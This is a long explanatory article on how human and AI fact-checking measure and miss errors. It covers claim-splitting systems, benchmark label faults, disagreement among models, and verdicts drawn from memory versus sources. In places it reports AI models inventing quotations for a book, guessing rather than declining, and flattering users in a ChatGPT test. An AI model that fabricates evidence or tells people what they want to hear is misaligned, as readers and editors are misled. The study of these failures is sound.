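Language models have made it easier to invent evidence by accident. In May 2026 Steven Rosenbaum, an American media executive, published *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI's effect on truth. Within weeks, he admitted that it contained quotations made up by AI. Reporters had found more than half a dozen fake or misattributed quotations in the parts they reviewed, according to The New York Times' *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*. Rosenbaum had used ChatGPT and Claude for research, writing and editing, and disclosed this in the acknowledgements.

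The technology journalist Kara Swisher had never said the words that Rosenbaum's book attributed to her. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett said that two quotations attributed to her book weren't in it and misstated her views. Meredith Broussard, a professor at New York University, had made the remark attributed to her, but in a radio interview, not in the book that Rosenbaum cited. The philosopher Lee McIntyre had said the first half of one quotation but not the second. He found the ideas consistent with his work, so even an expert on McIntyre might have accepted the quotation. A checker could confirm the wording only by consulting the original text or asking McIntyre.

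WIRED had published a 1,450-word excerpt from the book. AI Directory, a news digest, reports that the magazine rechecked the excerpt after the New York Times story and that its fact-checkers confirmed the quotes and facts. WIRED still removed the excerpt over concerns that AI had written or edited parts of it, which fact-checking could not settle.

### How many errors get through

These cases became known because the failures were spectacular, so they are weak evidence of how often checking fails. The share of errors that checkers catch would be more useful, but neither Der Spiegel's commission nor the Columbia investigators measured it. An editor could estimate it by giving the same article to two checkers who don't confer. Suppose the first finds 40 errors, the second finds 30, and 24 of the errors are on both lists. The first has then caught 24 of the 30 errors the second found, or 80%.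 This suggests that the first caught about 80% of all the errors, and that the article has about 50.

The estimate assumes that an error missed by one checker is no harder than average for the other to find. Suppose the article also has 20 invented details that neither checker could catch because both trust the writer. The true total is then 70, and the first checker's detection rate is only 57%. The commission's weekly in-depth check would help because it would bring in evidence the ordinary check doesn't use.

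Researchers have measured a related problem, quotation errors in medical papers, much more thoroughly. *Quotation Inaccuracy in Medicine*, a meta-analysis by Baethge and Jergas presented in 2025, combined 46 studies in which people compared citations with the works cited. Of 32,074 quotations, an estimated 16.9% were wrong (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%). About 8.0% of all quotations had major errors, meaning they did not agree at all with the cited work, and another 7.8% had minor ones, such as factual slips that didn't contradict the citing author's point. At these rates, a paper with 40 quotations would have about seven errors, three of them major.

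The same two researchers had estimated in 2015 that about 25% of quotations were wrong. Baethge and Jergas found no improvement over the past decade in either total or major errors, so the lower figure doesn't mean that authors have become more careful. Results also varied widely between studies, so the average may be far off for any particular journal. Journals with a higher impact factor tended to have fewer errors, but the correlation was weak.

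These errors are in published papers, so they remained after whatever checking the authors, reviewers and editors had done. Their frequency is also a realistic base rate for anyone planning to check citations. If 16.9% of quotations were wrong, the verifier in the earlier example, which catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct items, would be right in about 62% of its flags. If the editor cared only about major errors, and the verifier treated minor ones like correct quotations, the figure would drop to about 41%.

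### Corrections and agreement among fact-checkers

Post hoc fact-checkers publish corrections to their own work, but the number of corrections is a poor guide to the number of errors they make. *Beyond compliance* (Brautović, Grkeš Tošović and John, 2026) covers the 62 members of a European fact-checking network that requires them to correct known mistakes openly. From January 2024 to mid-October 2025, 42 members published a total of 490 corrections, and 19 published none. The median organisation published less than one correction per 100 fact checks.

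Most of the corrections were minor. In a random sample of 299, 18.7% changed the verdict or the basis of the method, while 57.1% updated facts without affecting the conclusion and 21.4% fixed typing errors or style. If the 18.7% share also held at the median organisation, it would have made a serious correction to fewer than one fact check in 500. That could mean its work is excellent, or that it rarely finds or admits its mistakes. Brautović and colleagues therefore treat the figures as a measure of openness. They found no significant relationship between how much an organisation published and how often it corrected itself. In about two thirds of the corrections, the organisation didn't say who was responsible for the error.

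Another approach is to see whether different organisations reach the same verdict on the same claim. Wikipedia's article on fact-checking cites a 2016 study in which PolitiFact, FactCheck.org and The Washington Post's Fact Checker mostly agreed. But a high rate of agreement can be less impressive than it sounds, because fact-checkers tend to pick claims that are probably false. If two organisations each rate 90% of claims false, they will agree on 82% of them even if their verdicts are otherwise unrelated. Researchers often correct for this with *Cohen's kappa*:

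$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed rate of agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the rate expected by chance. If the two organisations agreed on 91% of claims, kappa would be 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. For comparison, the three people who coded the European corrections using a written codebook reached 0.71 on a similar measure for more than two raters.

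The rate of agreement between fact-checkers also depends on how a researcher defines agreement. One organisation may rate a claim "false" and another "mostly false", which counts as disagreement unless the researcher groups similar ratings together. Two studies of the same organisations could therefore report very different figures. Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove the verdicts right, because fact-checkers who consult the same expert or use the same flawed statistics can all make the same mistake.

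## Deciding what to check: ambiguous and unverifiable claims

A magazine checker chooses what to check by underlining words in a draft. Automated systems usually rewrite the draft as a list of short claims, and a model then checks each claim separately. The model doesn't check anything left off the list, and if the rewriting alters a claim, the model checks the altered version.

### Splitting a text into claims

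*FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) popularised this approach for text written by language models. It split biographies into *atomic facts*, short sentences that each convey one piece of information, and calculated the share that Wikipedia supported, which was 58% for ChatGPT. Whole sentences were too coarse a unit because ChatGPT's contained 4.4 atomic facts on average, and 40% of them mixed supported facts with unsupported ones.

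FActScore is based on the assumptions that nobody could dispute whether Wikipedia supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that Wikipedia doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they roughly meet these conditions. Other kinds of writing contain opinions, advice and jokes, and splitting those produces claims that nobody can check. SAFE, a 2024 system that reused much of the FActScore method, extracted "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number". It also split a remark about Longwood House into four overlapping claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If a source supports only the first two, the remark scores 50%, even though half of that credit comes from the trivial claim that Longwood House is a place.

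*VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only verifiable claims. Each claim describes a single event or state, with the dates, places and other details needed to identify it. The model reads up to three sentences before the one it is splitting into claims and one after, so that it can replace "he" with a name. Three people compared the resulting lists with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements.

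*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) introduced Claimify, which divides claim extraction into three steps. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments".

1. *Selection.* A model decides whether the sentence contains anything checkable and removes the rest. Here it would keep everything, but if the writer had called the population "mind-blowing", that word would go.
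2. *Disambiguation.* The model looks for words or grammar with more than one possible meaning. If the sentence began "As of 2026, it has", the model would look in the surrounding text for what "it" is. When readers would probably not agree on the meaning, Claimify labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and drops it.
3. *Decomposition.* The model writes out claims that make sense alone, with brackets around any context that the sentence only implies.

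Systems differ in how finely they split text in the last step. RefChecker, another 2024 system, breaks text into triples of a subject, a relation and an object. TriQua also uses triples but adds qualifiers to them.

| System | Claims about the population of France |
|---|---|
| RefChecker | France has a population of 64.5 million. / That population was recorded in 2026. / That population excludes overseas departments. |
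| VeriScore | As of 2026, the population of France, excluding overseas departments, was 64.5 million. |
| TriQua | France has a population of 64.5 million (qualifiers: in 2026; excluding overseas departments). |

RefChecker's first claim has lost both qualifiers. A verifier that finds a figure including the overseas departments will wrongly flag the claim. It could also miss a real error. If the writer had wrongly said that 64.5 million *included* the overseas departments, the shortened claim would match a source that left them out, and the verifier would accept it.

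VeriScore keeps a claim's qualifiers, but one wrong year makes the whole claim fail. TriQua checks the claim with its qualifiers and then scores each part, so a wrong year loses the claim one point out of three. In a test on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, using a large Qwen3.5 model, TriQua's scores differed from human scores by 8.2 percentage points on average, compared with 8.5 for RefChecker and 9.0 for VeriScore. The gain is small, though biographies probably contain fewer complicated qualifiers than a policy report.

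### Claims the author never made

Splitting can also produce a claim that the author never made. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "Miller has been described as the architect of Trump's controversial immigration policies", which a bad split turns into "Miller has been described as an architect". A search might then find a building architect called John Miller, and the verifier would accept the claim on evidence about the wrong man. Dropping an attribution can also change the claim. If "The minister said that crime had doubled" becomes "Crime had doubled", the verifier may mark the claim false even though the article reported the minister correctly.

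Metropolitansky and Larson measured these problems on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot, using GPT-4o to run every method. About 99% of the claims from Claimify and VeriScore followed from the original text, compared with 89% of those from DnD, another splitting system. Every method also left out context that affected some verdicts. When the researchers added the context back and repeated the search, the verdict changed for 11.5% of Claimify's claims, the lowest share, and for up to 13% of claims from the other methods.

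More recent checks suggest that models now split text into claims quite reliably. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 extracted claims and found one that misrepresented the original and 13 that a reader couldn't understand without the surrounding text. *VetScore* (2026), a system for checking answers about animal health, had problems in 11 of 120 passages. Correcting these by hand changed the overall scores by less than one percentage point on average.

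A system can also leave claims off the list. VeriScore captured 56% of the checkable information in the Copilot answers, and Claimify captured 88%. If errors are as common in the information a system drops as in the information it keeps, a verifier that catches 80% of the errors in the claims it receives would catch 45% of all errors with VeriScore's list and 70% with Claimify's. VeriScore's caution makes more sense for its original purpose, comparing models, than for checking a report before publication.

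Some of what Claimify drops is checkable. A sentence in one Copilot answer cited CNN for the view that solar power is among the best solutions to the climate crisis, and added that it could dominate the US grid within 10 years. Claimify discarded the whole sentence, partly because it couldn't determine whether the prediction was CNN's or the writer's. A magazine checker would look up what CNN had reported and ask the writer to make the sentence clearer. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a method that uses similar steps and can return the label "Cannot be decontextualized". Such a label is useful if someone reads it, because a sentence dropped without one looks the same as a sentence that passed.

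Researchers still disagree about whether splitting claims improves verdicts. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) notes conflicting results and proposes that splitting helps only when the verifier has evidence matched to each smaller claim and judges those claims reliably. For short claims, Liu and colleagues describe checking the whole claim at once as a strong alternative. Splitting has a clearer advantage for a long report, because an editor couldn't tell from a single verdict which sentence to fix.

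### What a list of claims cannot show

The list of claims comes from the text, so it can't include a fact the writer left out. If an article about a drug makes 20 true claims about its benefits but never mentions that the drug damages the liver, a verifier will correctly accept all 20, and the article will still mislead readers. Der Spiegel's story about the search in the Brazilian jungle could pass a check for the same reason.

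FActScore does not measure missing facts. VeriScore calculates recall by dividing the number of supported claims by the median number for answers on similar subjects, up to a maximum of 1. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses this measure, with GPT-5 as the underlying model. But it depends only on how many supported claims an answer contains, not on which facts they cover, so the drug article scores 1 if the median is 20.

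To notice the missing liver damage, a verifier needs something to compare the article with, such as the report of the drug's clinical trial. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) does this for news previews, comparing the impression given by a headline and picture with the full story. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) has a separate label, "undercutter", for evidence that seems to support a claim until the reader learns of a missing condition or omitted context, but its method doesn't solve the problem of finding such evidence.

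In *Critical or Compliant?* (November 2025, revised in 2026 to cover newer models), Park, Deng and colleagues compared omissions with other flaws in reasoning. They had a model explain step by step whether the behaviour in each of 400 moral scenarios was acceptable. Each scenario consisted of a picture and a short text. They left some explanations unchanged, and in others they removed an important step, introduced a contradiction or invented a detail. Eight hundred people each read one explanation and said whether it contained a factual or logical error. Six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, looked for errors in the same material.

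| Flaw | Detection rate, people | Detection rate, range across six models |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 39% | 30–68% |
| Contradiction | 69% | 70–94% |
| Invented detail | 66% | 50–88% |

People also flagged 15.5% of the clean explanations, so their 39% for omissions overstates how well they detected them. Park and colleagues also repeated the model check five times on 50 explanations of each type. The check identified contradictions every time and invented details 96% of the time, but omissions only 28% of the time. All five attempts failed for 58% of the omissions, so repeating the check would have helped little.

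Changing the prompt helped much more. A generic prompt found 31% of omissions, while one that described the kinds of flaw to look for found 79%, and both flagged 20% of the clean explanations. A prompt aimed specifically at omissions found 90% but flagged half of the clean explanations. If 10% of explanations had an omission, about 15% of the generic prompt's flags would be correct, compared with 31% for the prompt that described kinds of flaw and 17% for the one aimed at omissions.

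Moral reasoning about pictures differs greatly from a factual report, and some participants may have thought the missing step too obvious to state. The models were also given the picture and the original text. A verifier given only a list of claims is even less likely to detect what is missing.

### Ambiguous claims and wrong answer keys

Claims that reach the list can still mean different things to different readers. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) looked for such claims in 14 benchmarks, sets of labelled examples used to compare verifiers. Each example pairs a statement with a document, and the verifier decides whether the document supports the statement. A model first read the statements without the documents, and the researchers discarded about 42% of the examples as ambiguous or unverifiable. One discarded statement was "This is not considered overpopulation",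 where it is unclear what "this" refers to.

Four models checked the 1,749 examples that remained after further filtering. Seo and colleagues then inspected 344 examples in which a model had disagreed with the official label and three model judges had all rated its reasons as sound. An ordinary evaluation would count every such disagreement as the model's error. The researchers judged the model clearly wrong in only 68 cases, the label wrong in 117, and the remaining 159 ambiguous.

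About 16% of the 1,749 examples have wrong or ambiguous labels. The true share may be higher, because nobody inspected the examples where all the models agreed with the label. The inspectors found the work hard. Each example took about four minutes, and two inspectors agreed only 52% of the time before a second round of review.

Ambiguity most often came from incomplete or indirect information in the document, for example when the document gave only part of a person's name and the statement gave all of it. Other examples required background knowledge, as in a football story where the reader had to know that "Red Devils" and "United" can both mean Manchester United. A few involved rounding, such as whether 1000.3 in the document supports 1000 in the statement.

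Correcting these faults changed the verifiers' ranking. MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically for this task, fell from second of nine to fifth, while OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second. The study tested 12 general-purpose models and MiniCheck, but the ranking excludes the four models that had helped to find the faulty labels.

On the ambiguous examples alone, o1 scored 9.4 out of 100, below the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B at 13.5. These scores are weak evidence of either model's ability, since examples entered that set because models' verdicts had differed from their labels. AI companies have since replaced most of these models, but faulty labels matter more as verifiers improve. If 6.7% of labels are wrong, as Seo and colleagues found, a perfect verifier will score 93.3%, and all of its apparent errors will come from wrong labels.

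### Disagreement among leading models

Claims from the public can be harder to classify than benchmark items. Lenz, a fact-checking company, gave 1,000 claims from its users to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3 Pro, a version of Gemini 3 Pro with web search, and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. Each model had to label every claim True, Mostly True, Misleading or False, without explanation. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Jordanov, May 2026) reports that the five did not all agree on 672 claims (67%). About half of these disagreements were between neighbouring labels, such as True and Mostly True. On 211 claims, at least one model answered True and another False.

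Lenz had no correct verdicts to compare the answers with, so 67% is a rate of disagreement and doesn't directly measure how often each model was wrong. Jordanov derives a minimum number of wrong labels by assuming that exactly one label is right for each claim. Under that assumption, at least one model was wrong on each of the 224 claims with a single dissenter, at least two on each of the 316 with two dissenters, and at least three on each of the 132 with no majority. The total is at least 1,252 wrong labels out of 5,000, or 25%.

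This assumption is doubtful. After kostaj posted *Disagreement among frontier LLMs on real-world fact-checks* on the forum Hacker News, a user called simonw objected that the two middle labels weakened the finding. One of the claims was that all almonds are grown in California. Four models called it False, and Claude Opus 4.7 called it Misleading. A reader would learn from either label that the claim is wrong.

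Lenz also rewrote the claims before the models saw them. One user had complained that Canadian authorities were jailing Christians for quoting the Bible. Lenz changed this to say that the authorities had jailed people "because of their Christian beliefs", a motive the user had only implied. All five models received the same wording, so the rewording can't have caused their disagreement, but a verdict on the new version may not answer the user's question.

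*Beyond Benchmarks* (Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova, 2026) reported a new version of the study in August, with different claims and newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol. All the models could search the web and gave reasons before choosing from five defined labels. At least one model disagreed with the others on 63% of the 997 claims, but one answered True and another False on only 3%. Jordanov and colleagues warn against comparing the two versions because the scale changed. Most of the disagreement again involved the middle of the scale. All five models chose True in 54% of the cases where at least three did, compared with 5% for Mostly True. Human fact-checkers also often disagree over labels like these.

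### Claims that the evidence cannot settle

Some datasets of fact-checked claims include the labels "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence" for claims that can't be labeled true or false. Song, Kim and Iyyer used similar categories when they had people compare 320 extracted claims with Google search results. The results supported 176 claims and contradicted 9. For 128 claims, the results neither supported nor contradicted some part of the claim. They both supported and contradicted the other 7.

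Song, Kim and Iyyer merged all claims that were not supported into a single "unsupported" category because so few were contradicted outright. That works for a score meant to reward well-supported writing. But an editor might read "unsupported" as "false", even though the evidence did not contradict 135 of the 144 claims in the category.

The labels describe the evidence, but a magazine also has to decide what to print. If the evidence is thin, the writer can hedge the claim, attribute it or cut it. If good sources conflict, the article can give a range or say that they disagree. Checkers mark a claim "on author" when the magazine accepts it on the writer's word. This suits things that only the writer could know, such as what a room smelled like, but it requires trusting the writer, and Relotius abused that trust. The mark makes little sense when a language model wrote the text, because the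 model has no first-hand experience of the events it describes.

Automated checks can miss hedged claims that are checkable. Claimify treats many sentences containing "could" or "may" as speculation and doesn't check them. It could easily drop "The drug may cause liver damage," although a checker could look for evidence of the risk. A magazine checker who adds "perhaps" does so after examining the evidence, to make the claim match it.

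Other claims have no single true value, however much evidence a checker collects. The length of Lake Victoria's shoreline is one example. Someone measuring it on a map with a long ruler will cut across small bays, while someone with a shorter ruler will follow them and get a larger figure. For many natural coastlines, the measured length *L* depends on the ruler length *r* approximately as

$$L(r) = C\,r^{1-D}$$

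where *C* is a constant and *D* describes how irregular the shore is. A straight shore has *D* = 1, and its length doesn't depend on the ruler. If *D* were 1.2, a ruler one tenth as long would make the shoreline about 1.6 times longer. The figure also depends on the water level and on whether the surveyor includes the islands.

Two reference works can give very different lengths for the same shore without either being mistaken, because the length depends on how the shore is measured. "Conflicting evidence" would be the closest label, but more evidence wouldn't resolve the conflict. A magazine checker could ask the writer to say how the surveyor measured the shore, or to drop the number if the story doesn't need it. A verifier that must answer true or false will probably accept the figure if it finds one source and flag it if it finds the other. A benchmark would then score the answer according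 to which source the benchmark's label came from.

Forcing a verdict on claims that merely lack evidence has a more predictable effect. Suppose a report makes 100 claims, 10 of them false. The verifier finds decisive evidence on 60 and correctly judges 54 true and 6 false. It finds nothing useful on the other 40, of which 36 are true and 4 are false.

| Treatment of the 40 unsettled claims | Missed errors | False alarms | Detection rate | Precision of flags |
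|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag them all | 0 | 36 | 100% | 22% |
| Accept them all | 4 | 0 | 60% | 100% |
| Return them as unsettled | 0 | 0 | 60% | 100% |

With the same evidence, the verifier can look excellent at catching errors or at avoiding false alarms, depending only on this rule. The third option avoids both missed errors and false alarms by leaving 40 claims, 4 of them false, for a person to check. A verifier could avoid every mistake by declining to judge anything, so its error rates mean little unless its developer also reports how many claims it left unsettled.

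Jordanov and colleagues decided against an "abstain" option because some models abstained on hard claims much more often than others, which would have made the answers difficult to compare. They also argue that withholding a verdict leaves the user without a result. That may be right for someone who wants a quick answer about a rumour, but an editor can do more with "unsettled" because they can still find another source, call someone or change the sentence.

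## Judging a claim from memory and from sources

When a language model judges a claim from memory, its answer gives no reliable sign of whether it met the fact on thousands of pages in training, on one, or never. A grounded check has more steps:

1. The model turns the claim into one or more search queries.
2. A search engine or database returns documents.
3. The model, or a separate program, picks out the passages that bear on the claim.
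4. The model compares those passages with the claim, including its dates, numbers and qualifiers.
5. It accepts the claim, flags it, or reports that the evidence doesn't settle it.

Write *r* for the share of claims on which the first three steps find decisive evidence, *c* for the model's accuracy when it has that evidence, and *m* for its accuracy when it has to fall back on memory. Its overall accuracy is then

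$$r\,c + (1-r)\,m$$

If *r* is 60%, *c* is 95% and *m* is 65%, the model is right 83% of the time. Perfect judgement of the evidence would raise this only to 86%, while a search that found the evidence for 90% of claims would raise it to 92%. The formula is optimistic because it assumes that a failed search does no harm. A search may return a misleading page and make the model less accurate than it would be from memory alone.

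### Verdicts from memory

A model's training data ends at a certain date, and without a search the model has no information about later events. PolitiFact found this problem in 2023 when it tested the free version of ChatGPT on 40 of its fact-checked claims. The chatbot lacked recent information and also tended to tell people what they wanted to hear.

In *Scaling Truth*, Qazi, Khan and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test, with 5,000 claims in 47 languages that professional fact-checkers had rated clearly true or clearly false. The nine models dated from 2024 or earlier and had no web access. The researchers asked most of them simple questions such as "Is this true?" in the language of the claim, and also gave all nine models detailed instructions based on professional guidelines. They counted only an unequivocal answer as a verdict, so "probably false" counted as declining to judge.

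| Model | Claims given a verdict | Verdicts that were right | Wrong verdicts per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | up to 88% | about 60% | about 350 |
| GPT-4o | under 40% | up to 89% | about 45 |
| o1-preview | 72% | 84% | about 115 |

The last column is approximate because the figures for Llama-2 7B and GPT-4o are extremes, but the pattern is clear. Small models usually gave a firm answer and were often wrong, while large ones were more accurate but often declined to judge. Qazi and colleagues compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which less competent people overrate their ability. The comparison is loose, because they measured how often a model gave a firm answer, not how sure it was. They worry that small organisations will choose the cheap, overconfident models. At November 2024 prices, checking 1,000 claims cost $88.75 with o1-preview, $2.22 with GPT-4o and less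 than 10 cents with the smallest models.

About 59% of the 5,000 claims were false, so a program that called every claim false would have done about as well as Llama-2 7B. The researchers had deliberately included extra true claims in the sample. In the pool of 137,393 claims they drew from, 91% were false, and calling every claim false would have beaten GPT-4o's best figure.

Most models also did worse on claims about the Global South. For five of the nine, the accuracy of their verdicts was 6% to 12% lower than on claims about the Global North. The larger models gave fewer verdicts on claims about the Global South, and several gave 22% to 28% fewer.

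### How often newer models guess

Newer models know far more, but some still guess when they don't know. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and business. Models answer without searching, and they lose points for a wrong answer but not for declining. The testing firm Artificial Analysis also calculates how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines this guessing rate, which the firm calls the hallucination rate, as

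$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

Leading models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in late October, gives rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave even higher rates for OpenAI's newest models, 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

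A model with a high guessing rate may still know a lot, because the rate leaves out the questions it gets right. The firm's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which makes it possible to estimate how many of every 100 questions a model got right and wrong.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 |
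| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 |

Claude Opus 5.5 answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon but also gave more than three times as many wrong answers. An editor who plans to look up whatever the model can't answer would probably prefer Carbon. Davidson and colleagues found that models often recognise facts they cannot produce, so these are not error rates for verdicts. But a model that makes up answers instead of declining to answer may well make up verdicts too.

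Scores have risen quickly. When the test appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models gave more right answers than wrong ones, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, had a net score of 13 (The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*). Less than a year later, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, after Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy.

### Memory, search and curated evidence compared

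Matthew DeVerna of Stanford led a test of all three sources of information on the same claims, reported in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 15 models from 2024 and early 2025 more than 6,000 claims from PolitiFact's archive. The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or answer "Not Enough Information".

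The researchers scored the models with *macro F1*. For each label, *P* is the share of the model's uses of it that match PolitiFact's, and *R* is the share of PolitiFact's uses that the model matches. The score for the label is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

and macro F1 is the average over the six labels. Picking labels at random would score at most about 0.17.

| Information available | Macro F1 |
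|---|---|
| Memory only, range for standard models | about 0.1–0.3 |
| GPT-4o, memory only | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o with its own web search | about 0.77 |
| GPT-4o with curated summaries | 0.90 |

From memory, some models did no better than chance, partly because rating a "False" claim "Mostly False" counts as an error. Models built to reason at length before answering gained only 0.06 on average. Search helped OpenAI's models a lot, but it made Google's worse. Gemini 2.0 Flash included a link in just 14 of its answers, which suggests that it rarely found or used anything relevant. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes the gains from search as inconsistent. They did vary between companies, but a rise from 0.27 to 0.77 is large.

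For the curated condition, DeVerna and colleagues had GPT-3.5 summarise about 24,000 PolitiFact articles. A retrieval program then fetched the summaries most similar to each claim. When it fetched six, the right one was among them 98% of the time. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict in brackets, so a model could score well by finding the right summary and copying its label. Copying labels would help with old rumours that keep coming back, but it is much weaker evidence for the researchers' conclusion that models reason well enough and mainly lack the right information. To test that conclusion, they would have to remove the verdicts from the summaries and see how far the scores fell.

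The results for models with search have a similar weakness. In 46% of its answers, GPT-4o with search linked to the PolitiFact article that had judged the claim. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) notes that the evidence supplied with benchmark claims often comes from the fact-check that states the ruling. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that agents that search the web at length before answering score high partly because benchmark answers have leaked online. High scores on old claims may therefore be a poor guide to how well a model judges claims that nobody has checked yet.

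### Before and after a fact-check appears

From February 2026, reporters at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several chatbots a neutral question about each claim just before publishing their own article, and asked it again afterwards. They used three Gemini models (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro), ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4.

Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in five months, 33 before the articles appeared and 6 after. Several involved more than one model. Most of the 33 earlier errors concerned pictures or videos. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair plane window as real, and Gemini 3.1 Pro mistook a Corpus Christi procession in Poland for a protest in Southampton. Full Fact doesn't give the total number of answers, so nobody can calculate an error rate from its list.

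Once an article was online, the chatbots often cited it and corrected their answers. All the models that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture did this. But Gemini 3.1 Pro still labelled real footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated. Grok dropped an invented quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then wrote that he was not the mayor.

Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and said that its website consistently debunked the same claims. The complaint about outdated models is fair for the two Gemini 2.5 models, but less so for 3.1 Pro. Google ran its retest after Full Fact had contacted the company, when the published fact-checks could have supplied the answers. OpenAI also objected to the use of the developer channel, and added that some questions contained links to social media posts instead of the pictures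 or videos. If ChatGPT couldn't open a post, it should have declined to answer, but a wrong answer given without access to the picture is little evidence of how well it judges images.

*VeriTaS* (2026) tested models including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on claims from the first three months of 2026, with and without search. Almost all of them did worst on claims about videos, which fits Full Fact's experience.

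Gavi's *AI shows promise in the fight against fake news* cites a preliminary study in which an early 2025 version of Grok agreed with human fact-checkers about 55% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64% of the time. AI has also been used to write Community Notes, the corrections that users attach to posts on X. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, human raters judged AI-written notes helpful about as often as notes written by people, although a note can seem helpful and still be wrong. The quality of the AI-written notes depended heavily on who had built the bot.

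### Asking the right question

A check against sources can go wrong at the first step, before the model has read anything. In November 2025, PolitiFact examined Grokipedia, Elon Musk's AI-written encyclopedia, and judged that the sentence "Physics is traditionally the first award presented in the Nobel Prize ceremony" appeared to be wrong, because the prize for medicine had come first in recent years.

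Mike Caulfield, who teaches students to check facts, planned to use the sentence as an example of an AI error. He recounts in *We're not taking the fact-checking powers of AI seriously enough* that he first ran it through a 3,500-word set of instructions he had written for Claude, which makes the model search in several rounds and look for evidence against its first answer. Claude found that the sentence was right. Medicine is the first prize announced, in October, but physics is the first presented at the ceremony. Caulfield confirmed this from the ceremony's programme and a video of it. PolitiFact corrected its article after asking the Nobel Foundation's staff, who agreed.

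Caulfield thinks PolitiFact misread the sentence and then looked for the wrong document. Someone who searches for the announcement schedule will find an authoritative page that seems to disprove the claim. A model that tries several readings of a claim can help an editor avoid this mistake, but this is only one case, and Caulfield wrote about it because the model succeeded. The free version of Google's AI search confused the two events and gave the wrong answer, while a version costing $20 a month got it right. Results from free chatbots, which many people use, can therefore understate what a newsroom could get from a paid model.

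### Bad sources and copied ones

Caulfield finds that when models with search make mistakes, they have usually misread the search results or weighted them badly, and have seldom invented something. Their first answers on popular science rely too much on social media. In Full Fact's test, a Gemini model claimed that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, linking to the kind of fake news article that Full Fact often debunks.

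A secondary source can also look like a primary one. The researcher Renée DiResta complained that Grokipedia repeated false claims about her work. Caulfield traces these claims to material that somebody entered into congressional proceedings, and he describes entering such material as a common way for politicians to make a rumour look like a fact. The resulting document is official, but it proves only that someone submitted the claim to Congress. A verifier that ranks sources by where they appear will trust such a document too much.

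DeVerna and colleagues examined the websites that OpenAI's search models cited. Nearly 99% of the sources had a credible rating from NewsGuard, a company that grades news sites, but the mix leaned left politically even with PolitiFact excluded. The researchers couldn't tell whether the lean came from the models, the search engine or the kinds of site that publish reliable information. A site's rating also can't show whether a particular article contains original reporting.

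Pages that copy each other cause a different problem. Suppose a verifier initially gives a claim a 50% chance of being true, and a typical page is three times as likely to repeat the claim if it is true as if it is false. One page that repeats it raises the probability to 75%. Three pages that established the fact independently raise it to 96%, but if two of them copied the third, it should stay at 75%. A model can follow citations back to the original figures, as Der Spiegel's checker did with the coffee claim, if its instructions and budget allow. A model that reads only the top few results and finds that they agree will be far too confident. Propagandists can exploit this. Caulfield cites NewsGuard's finding that Russian sites have published millions of articles, whose content gets into AI answers on subjects that few other sites cover.

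### Reading the evidence

A model may miss the right passage even when a search has found it. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) tested how much this depends on the length of the text and the position of the evidence. They used five open models from 2024 and 2025 and three sets of claims that were either supported or refuted. The models were right 53% to 83% of the time when given only the claims, and 61% to 85% of the time when also given the evidence with no other text.

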